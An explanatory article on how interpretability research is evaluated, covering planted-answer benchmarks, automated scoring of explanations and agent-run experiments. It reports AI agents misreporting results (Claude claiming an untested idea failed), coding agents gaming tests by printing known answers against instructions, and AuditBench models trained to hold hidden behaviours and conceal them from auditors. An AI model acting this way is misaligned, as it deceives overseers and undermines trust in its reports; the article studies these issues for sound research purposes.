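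Participants also improved their scores with tricks they didn't understand. Two teams independently found that multiplying the result of a standard formula by about 0.992 cut the error to a third of its previous value, and nobody could explain why. If scoring is based only on accuracy, such a constant scores as well as a theory that predicts it would.

The evaluator also had loopholes. ARC had warned that participants could hack the program that counted arithmetic operations. One participant reported to the organizers that it did not count some additions, which roughly doubled the available budget. For most of the first phase, the top scores were about a thousand times better than any published method could achieve, until the organizers removed the two entries that had produced them. Some participants also tuned their methods to the 50 public networks, although the organizers graded every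 entry on 50 hidden ones too.

The second phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge prohibited any calculation outside the official counter and cut daily submissions per team from 50 to 10 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). The networks became wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which should favour mechanistic methods. In jamesrahenry's own measurements, formulas and sampling were almost equal at the first phase's dimensions, but at a width of 1,024 formulas stayed ahead of sampling even at 48 layers. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

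jamesrahenry reports that in nearly all of the final write-ups from the first phase, language-model agents had run most of the experiments while people directed and checked them. One participant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the contest.

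## What can be scored when the right answer was planted in advance?

ARC's contest used networks with random weights, but researchers can also deliberately put a known mechanism into a network. Just as someone can easily multiply 89 by 97 and give somebody else 8,633 to factor, a researcher can build an object with a known structure, hide that structure from an interpretability method, and score the method on how much of the structure it recovers.

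Planting the answer in advance provides the ground truth that ordinary language models lack. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without this ground truth to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. Researchers have planted answers in artificial activations, small transformers and the behaviour of large language models.

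### Activations with 16,384 known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find the features that a language model uses, but nobody has a list of those features to compare its results with. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each sample, the program selects which features are active (about 34 on average), gives each a strength, and passes only their sum to the SAE.

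With so many features in so few dimensions, the directions overlap, and a strongly active feature can look like weak activity in several others. The program also imitates some of the structure of language. The most common features are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest. 10,880 of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

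The main score, *F1*, measures whether the SAE's features are active at the right times. The evaluator pairs each learned feature with the planted feature closest to it in direction. Suppose the planted feature is active on 100 samples, the learned one on 120, and both on 90. The learned feature's precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.82.

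A second score, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between the directions of learned and planted features that have been matched one to one. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested had an average F1 of 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

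The planted features also exposed a flaw in judging an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the activations, as researchers often do. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left out, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and alignment. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. On a real language model, which has no planted features to check against, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

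### Claude's research sprints

In March 2026, Chanin gave this benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6 and left the model running overnight. In each "research sprint", Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. By morning it had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day with occasional advice from Chanin, F1 was 0.97 and alignment had risen from 0.78 to 0.84.

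The most original change was a new encoder, the part of an SAE that determines which features are active. An ordinary encoder does this in one step, which is unreliable when feature directions overlap. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and only the first is active, with strength 5. An encoder that measures how far the input points along each direction will give the second feature a false activation of 1.

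Claude found a 2010 paper on *dictionary learning*, an older field that also represents data as sparse combinations of learned patterns. The paper's method corrects an initial guess. Claude's version reconstructs the input from that guess, encodes the remaining error, and adds 0.3 times the result to the guess. In the example, this lowers the false activation from 1 to 0.7 and barely changes the true one, so the SAE is more likely to discard the false one. One correction worked best. With more than three, reconstruction improved but the SAE matched the planted features less well, much as with the Matching Pursuit SAEs.

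Chanin had not heard of this method and was impressed that Claude found it. But the improvement was partly a joint effort. Of the five main changes, Claude came up with the encoder and a new loss function without prompting. At least two of the others were already options in Chanin's code, and Chanin had suggested one of those in the instructions. Claude also tended to build on its first successes instead of trying very different ideas. In one sprint, a bug kept the code from testing the idea at all, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work.

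Another researcher's Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method, which removed active features that did not help the reconstruction. That is higher than the probes' 0.97, which Chanin had treated as a ceiling. Repeated runs on this benchmark give very similar scores, so little of these gains is due to luck. The greater risk is that the agents adapted their methods to one set of artificial activations. Chanin suspects this happened to some extent and plans to test the changes on a range of synthetic models with different properties.

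Results on real language models have been mixed. The new encoder seems to fail there with the 0.3 correction, and with smaller corrections Chanin could not separate any benefit from noise. Chanin thinks another of the changes, sorting features by how often they are active, is almost certainly an improvement, but has not been able to prove it.

### Why the real test costs so much more

The standard test on real models is a collection of proxies. *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) began with eight evaluations because no single metric could measure how good an SAE was. Karvonen suggested under the announcement that SAEs could be a good early target for automated research, since six small ones could be trained for about $1 of computing. Evaluation is the expensive part. Chanin estimates that properly testing one design change can easily cost more than $1,000, because averaging out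 the noise requires many SAEs with different random seeds and different numbers of active features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured that noise by scoring the same SAE five times. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average for the steadiest metrics and 23% for one of the worst. Chanin also trained four similar designs from three random seeds each, and on many metrics a different design scored best for each seed. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably told the designs apart. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, the proxy that Matching Pursuit SAEs do well on without finding the right features.

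Planted features can also show whether a metric is valid. One SAEBench metric, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built an equivalent test from planted features and used it to score 35 trained SAEs and a perfect SAE made from the correct answers. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better SAEs tended to score lower.

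A related metric, *targeted probe perturbation*, did not correlate with alignment at its standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. An agent told to improve either score could have spent thousands of dollars making SAEs worse. The planted test could not check every metric, because some require real text or a real language model.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

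Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, plants a whole algorithm by converting a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its example programs reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the marking step into an MLP layer and the averaging step into an attention head. A method for finding circuits should therefore pick out those two components.

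These transformers are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make one more realistic by compressing a model that sorts numbers. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the planted description no longer accurately described it. It appeared to store each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original program used a separate slot for each position.

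Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, solve this problem by training new transformers to implement the planted algorithm. During training, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the marks for "xacx" replace those for "aaaa", the model should output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, and training penalizes any other answer. Training also penalizes the model if copying activations from a component outside the planted circuit changes the output. They trained their main models until the models passed both tests every time on the validation data. InterpBench contains 86 transformers made this way, with weights distributed much more like those of ordinary models.

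The planted circuits are still only approximately true. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of copying them from another input, components outside the circuit did affect the output. The same sensitivity to the type of ablation makes faithfulness scores hard to interpret. Planting an algorithm can also fail outright. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on 30 more programs, and only eight of the resulting models passed their checks.

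Circuit-finding methods give every connection in the model a score. InterpBench measures how often a connection inside the planted circuit outscores one outside it. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand could not show whether ACDC was better than an older method called Subnetwork Probing. On InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

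Planted circuits can also serve as training data. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize circuit connections, using 25 models with known circuits, and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and a second new method, fitted separately to each model, reached 0.950. These scores are less impressive if circuits are small. With 10 true connections and 500 false ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an average of 25 false connections rank above each true one.

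### Can agents explain a planted circuit?

Finding a circuit is easier to automate than explaining what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. The agents received each circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs. For each component, they observed its activations, proposed a role and tested the proposal with an intervention. The original programs supplied the correct answers. Using these circuits also prevented agents from succeeding by recalling published research, as they might with a famous circuit such as the one for indirect object identification (the Mary and John task).

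The best agent at classifying components ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and put 79% of them in the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have given 44%. The best agent at describing the overall task ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and was right 83% of the time. Its descriptions of individual components were weaker, averaging 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two language models graded the descriptions by comparing them with the planted answers, and their grades agreed well with human grades on a sample.

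The agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses and had most of their problems when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% for Sonnet 4.6.

A correct description of the task does not show that an agent has understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed sequence of steps. It described the overall task correctly as often as their own agent did, but it carried out an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Scores for individual components are more informative because a high score is harder to get from the examples alone.

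### Language models trained to keep a secret

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses AI agents as the auditors, which can repeat the same investigation with different tools.

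AuditBench has 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different behaviours. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, either with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The weaker version showed them good evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalized confessions.

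The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because an audit could succeed with nine wrong guesses. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text rather than as a conversation. The same technique without the second model gave no improvement, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it.

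Interpretability tools did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including SAEs, two kinds of steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with interpretability tools (percentage points) |
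|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Over all 56 models, the average effect is almost exactly zero, partly because one tool, steering the models towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Steering produced false admissions of faults, which the agent then investigated. The other four tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone.

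Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. On the model that cheats at programming, SAEs found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, however, SAEs raised successes from one to eight out of 16 by drawing the agent's attention to the subject.

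Sheshadri and colleagues needed a separate evaluator to develop these tools, because full audits took too many resources to repeat for every design decision. They used a quicker test of whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests did not always help the investigator agent, which was a small model. A more capable model might make better use of the same evidence.

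### Do results on planted answers carry over?

The common objection to all of these tests is that planted structure may be unlike anything ordinary training produces. SynthSAEBench assumes that features are linear directions, which may not be true of real features. Each InterpBench model performs one task, while a language model performs many at once. A behaviour planted with a few thousand training examples may also leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually during a model's main training.

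The usual reply is that a test with planted answers sets a minimum standard. If an SAE can't recover features that fit its assumptions exactly, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where those assumptions may be false. On this view, passing the test only justifies trying the method on a harder one.

This reply holds as long as the planted case really is easier, which may not be true of InterpBench for some methods. Gupta and colleagues found that basic attribution patching did poorly there and that the models' gradients, which the method depends on, were extremely small. They suspect that training the models to pass every intervention test made the gradients small. If so, the method did poorly because of how they planted the circuits. SynthSAEBench could also be harder than real models in one respect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as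 much as a billion features would in a small language model, and nobody knows whether real models have that many.

There is some evidence that results carry over. SynthSAEBench reproduces several findings from real language models, including the gap between SAEs and probes and the poor features of Matching Pursuit SAEs. But its designers already knew of these findings, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting them would have been. For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. InterpBench's results were closer to those of normally trained models than Tracr's were, although the normally trained models were also small and performed the same simple tasks.

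Other results carried over badly, including those for Claude's encoder and the ranking of agents that explain circuits. Khan and colleagues gave three of their agents a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten components and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions on the planted circuits, explained only one. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activations were correlated with the answer, and the real circuit included components that were misleading in this way. The reversal is large, but this is only one circuit, and the researchers had to establish the reference answers themselves through interventions.

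AuditBench shows that results may not carry over even from one kind of planting to another. Its best tool, which has the model continue plain text, succeeded on 86.6% of audits when the behaviour was planted using documents and the training against confessing was weaker. The tool probably worked because continuing plain text leads a model to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. When the behaviour was planted using conversations and the training against confessing was stronger, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models is most like one that has learned to hide something by itself.

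The objection is most serious when an agent optimizes against a single planted object, because the agent can exploit features that real models don't share. Varying the object gives some protection. When Chanin tried several reasonable versions of the synthetic model, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true alignment ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only the most favourable version would have concluded the metric was excellent. Planted tests for research agents therefore need held-out objects too, preferably built by a different method from the objects used in the search.

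## Can a written explanation of a model's internals be scored automatically?

The features an ordinary language model learns in training have no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers usually test whether an explanation helps a reader predict when the feature will be active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, too many for people to check, so the reader is usually another language model.

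### Predicting activations from an explanation

OpenAI researchers introduced the standard method, *simulation scoring*, for single neurons (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps. The researchers run the model on 50,000 texts and show the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly to a second language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short explanation. A third model, the *simulator*, reads the explanation and some test text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

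r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text is "Please don't stop at the bus stop", and the feature's activation is 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other six words. A simulator given the correct explanation should predict these activations exactly and score 1. If the explanation is only "the word 'stop'", the simulator will predict 8 on both uses of the word, and the score falls to 0.65. But if the text ends at "don't stop", both explanations score 1. Simulation scoring therefore tends to favour explanations that are too broad.

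*Detection scoring* needs much less computing. The scorer reads the explanation and several short texts, then picks the texts it expects to activate the feature. The score is the average of its accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts. Suppose the feature is active on two texts containing "don't stop" and two containing "won't stop", and inactive on four others. An explanation that is too narrow, "'stop' after 'don't'", scores 75% because the scorer misses the two texts with "won't". With an explanation that is too broad, "the word 'stop'", the scorer finds all four active texts, so the score depends on which inactive texts the researchers choose. It is 100% if they choose random texts that don't contain "stop", but 75% if two of the texts mention a bus stop.

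EleutherAI estimated that running detection on a million features with a small commercial model would cost about $125 at 2024 prices, compared with $4,700 for simulation. But the two methods often disagree. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.44 between them over 600 scores.

A low score is hard to interpret, because the explanation may be bad or the neuron may have no simple explanation. OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 reached 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) separates the two possibilities by leaving out the explanation. In its *intruder detection* test, the scorer sees texts that activate a feature along with one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one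 out. Across 56 features, a language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.84. The test is a good way to check whether a feature has a recognizable pattern, but a research agent can't use it to check whether its description of the pattern is right.

Even a perfect prediction of a neuron's activations doesn't show what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or help it count sentences. Bills and colleagues also had a causal test that replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test took so much computing that they mostly used the correlation instead.

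Some features are easier to explain by their effects on a model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words connected with reputation. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.6, when guessing gives 0.5. For such features they propose *intervention scoring*, which measures how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation after reading text that the subject model wrote with the feature turned up. Features of this kind scored as interpretable by this method, but not by those based on activations.

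### Random networks with good scores

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so explanations of its features should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights, then scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE using *fuzzing*, a version of detection in which the scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation.

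For the largest model, the trained and random versions had very similar scores. The difference was larger for small models. A control that received fresh random noise in place of each word scored close to chance, so the test was not passing everything.

The likely reason is that a random network still processes the word "cat" in much the same way each time. An SAE can learn a feature for "cat", and the explanation "the word 'cat'" will predict the feature's activity well. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract ideas. The scoring method doesn't account for this difference. It can correctly rate an explanation as accurate even when the feature reveals nothing about what the model learned.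 A research agent told to raise the average score could do so by filling an SAE with single-word features.

Averaging causes another problem because it counts every feature equally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs with thousands of features each. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input. The features that contributed most were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE can therefore have a good average score while its most heavily used features have poor explanations.

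Comparisons between studies are unreliable too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the sampling method, the explainer and the prompt wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did.

### Getting the right answers by counting marks

A scorer can do well on some of these tests without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. In the correctly marked texts, the program marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In the incorrectly marked texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the correct texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the correct texts leave unmarked, so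 the incorrect texts had an average of 3.6 marks and the correct ones 1.9.

For one feature in GPT-2 small, every correct text had one mark and every incorrect text had two, so counting marks gave the right answer on all 25. Over 500 features, a rule given only the number of marks in the incorrect texts was right 96.9% of the time, while the language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 other features, a rule that had to work out the pattern from the marks alone was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models. The result for this second rule was unclear on a small set of tests for another model, Gemma.

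Simulation scores on Neuronpedia's texts have a similar weakness. Each active text is a 17-token window centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is usually on the ninth token. A simulator that always predicts activity only on that token gets an average correlation of 0.73.

Language models don't necessarily use the shortcut. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, and the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. A published difference between two SAEs also hardly changed. Existing rankings may therefore be sound, even though a high score by itself is poor evidence for an explanation.

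The shortcuts matter more if somebody trains a model to do the scoring. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts without the explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Another useful check is to give the scorer a different feature's explanation. On new texts cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 on average with the right explanation and 0.01 with the wrong one.

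### Comparing an agent's answers with published research

Predicting activations is a less helpful test for explanations of a circuit, because researchers want to know what each component contributes to a task. One option is to give a research agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether the agent reaches the same conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published analyses. One covered how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, and another covered the same task in a Pythia model. The largest circuit, in LLaMA-7B, had 64 attention heads that keep track of objects in boxes. After reading that the apple is in box C, the model can use them to predict what box C contains.

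The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and the list of components in the circuit. It studied one component at a time. In each round it read its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It could check which words an attention head attended to, convert the model's intermediate activations into next-word predictions, or copy a component's activations from one prompt to another. Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles. To score the results, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

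The agent's answers were fairly close to the published ones but usually didn't match them completely. A much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step, without letting it run more experiments. Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to distrust this comparison, which would otherwise suggest that designing experiments brought the agent little benefit.

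Scoring explanations against published answers would penalize an agent for accurately reporting what the published work got wrong, and the published answers may be wrong or incomplete. The Pythia paper describes one attention head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. In the box task, several heads did not consistently behave as the original paper described.

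The score also doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. The agent often wrote new prompts to test whether a hypothesis held more widely, for example by replacing people with companies. The one-step system couldn't do this, but it received the same credit for the same answer.

Khan and colleagues measured how often agents could correctly explain planted circuits without testing their hypotheses. When they removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 75% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. Testing helped, but most of the correct answers didn't depend on it.

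The third problem is memorization. Claude listed the individual heads in the Mary and John circuit and their published roles when asked about it without running any experiments. This was easy to miss during the study because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, rarely used the paper's terms, and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. For the box task, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

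To find out how much memory contributed, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the Mary and John task with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

Accuracy hardly changed until the noise level α reached 0.7, then dropped sharply for both systems. If Claude had relied only on memory, the noise would have made no difference, so Claude used the evidence at least in part. The stability at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

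### How reliable is a language model as the judge?

Khan and colleagues took the lower grade when their two judge models disagreed, so that a wrong claim was less likely to get credit. They checked the resulting grades more directly, by comparing them with two people's grades on ten tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the models and the people was 0.76 for descriptions of components and 0.80 for descriptions of whole tasks. Between the two people, it was 0.83 for components and 0.96 for whole tasks.

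These judges were good enough to compare agents, but they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether two descriptions meant the same thing. Deciding whether an explanation of an unfamiliar component is true is much harder, and agreement on matching descriptions is little evidence that the judges could do it.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to, called KQ, and another that determines what information it copies from them, called OV. The researchers swap each set separately between two heads, run the model on 40 prompts and measure how far the next-word probabilities move. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the probabilities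 are unchanged. The distance between the two heads is

½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The *silhouette score* measures this for each head as

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score for five of the six tasks. The last column gives the rank correlation, across runs, between this score and agreement with the published groups.

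| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

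The published groups beat random ones on every task, which is good evidence that the swaps measure something real. The agent's groups also beat random ones, but were worse on average than the published ones. Its best run beat the published groups on three tasks. The agent may have found a better grouping, or one of its 15 attempts may just have been lucky.

The test scores only how the agent groups the heads, so an agent could sort every head correctly, describe each group wrongly and still get full marks. Two heads may also look interchangeable because neither has much effect on the 40 prompts. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Its main attraction for automated research is that a program can run it on a circuit nobody has studied, where the agent has no published answer to remember.

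### Choosing one feature out of 131,072

Researchers can avoid judging explanations by asking an agent to find a feature and then testing the feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, cats and tax filing. For each concept, the agent had to choose the best match among 131,072 SAE features in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. It could write its own test texts and see how strongly any feature responded to them.

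The benchmark measures *selectivity* on texts about the concept and on controls, some of them deliberately confusing, such as an English text about the Portuguese language. The score is

100 × (2 × AUROC − 1),

with a minimum of 0. Here AUROC is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a text about the concept than to a control.

The *steering* score measures whether turning up the feature brings the concept into the model's answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it expresses the concept. If the average rating is 2.5 with the feature turned up, 0.5 with no change and 0.7 with a random direction of the same size, the score is 100 × (2.5 − 0.7) / 4 = 45. A third score, *rank*, compares the feature's prominence among all features with that of a reference feature chosen by experts.

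| Score | Experts' feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |

The agents were much closer to the experts on selectivity than on steering, and their tools probably explain part of the difference. The search interface reported activations and ranks, but agents couldn't test how steering with a feature changed the model's answers before choosing one. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well they would steer if they had an evaluator for it.

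Agents also misread the measurements they had. In the search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English to test candidates, but then submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). In another task, it correctly rejected a promising "cat" feature after noticing that the feature responded to "copycat" and "catalytic".

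Experts chose the reference features, which may not be the best available. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different Portuguese feature that separated the test texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, compared with 85.0 for the experts' feature. This feature's rank score was only 4 because it was less strongly active. Someone who wanted the model to write Portuguese would have little reason to prefer the experts' feature. Rank is defined by the experts' choice, but selectivity and steering test each feature directly, so agents could in principle beat the experts on steering.

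The steering score depends on one language model's ratings and doesn't measure the quality of the answers. GPT-4o also rated how well each answer followed its instructions and flagged answers that had broken down, but neither affects the main score. On the real estate task, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than some other agents did. That feature brought more real estate content into the answers, but 52.5% of them broke down, compared with 32.5% for the narrower feature. An agent that optimized this score could easily choose features that damage the model's writing.

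### Asking questions about a description

Another way to score a description is to see whether a language model can answer questions from it. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, did this for small statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. For example, one model's description includes the equation

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

A language model gets only the description and has to work out what the statistical model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. A program can check the answer, 5.97, by running the statistical model. Other questions are about which input matters most, or which input value would produce a given prediction.

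Coding agents used 43 such tests to design new kinds of statistical models, aiming for accurate predictions and descriptions that a language model could use. Singh and colleagues kept another 157 tests hidden. Most of the new designs did well on both sets, but some scored much lower on the hidden tests. Several of these printed the answers to the 43 known tests in their descriptions, even though the researchers had told the agents not to.

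The same approach could work for explanations of a language model's components, as long as a program can get the correct answers by running the model. It would still reward some simplified explanations. Several of the best designs calculate their predictions with a complicated formula but print a simpler one. A reader can use the simpler formula to answer the test questions within the allowed error, without learning the formula that produces the predictions.

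## Which interpretability questions have no evaluator, and can one be built?

A description of a model can answer every test question correctly and still leave out most of what the model does. Researchers have no usable way to score what an explanation of a large model omits, and some other basic questions in interpretability also lack a good evaluator. Sometimes there is no ground truth, sometimes the answer would take too much time or computing to get, and sometimes a program returns a score that poorly measures what researchers want to know. Extra computing can solve the second problem, but in the third case it makes the score more precise without making it more valid.

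### Is the explanation complete?

ARC defines a complete explanation using a method it calls *surprise accounting*. The method measures surprise in bits, and one bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. It adds the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the model.

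ARC's explanation of its ten-parameter model probably meets this standard. It relies on the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), and on which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions (4 bits). It also relies on two pairs of coefficients being equal to within one part in 2^11 (22 bits). The total is 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimization. The same region-by-region approach fails for deep networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon need far more bits than the weights contain.

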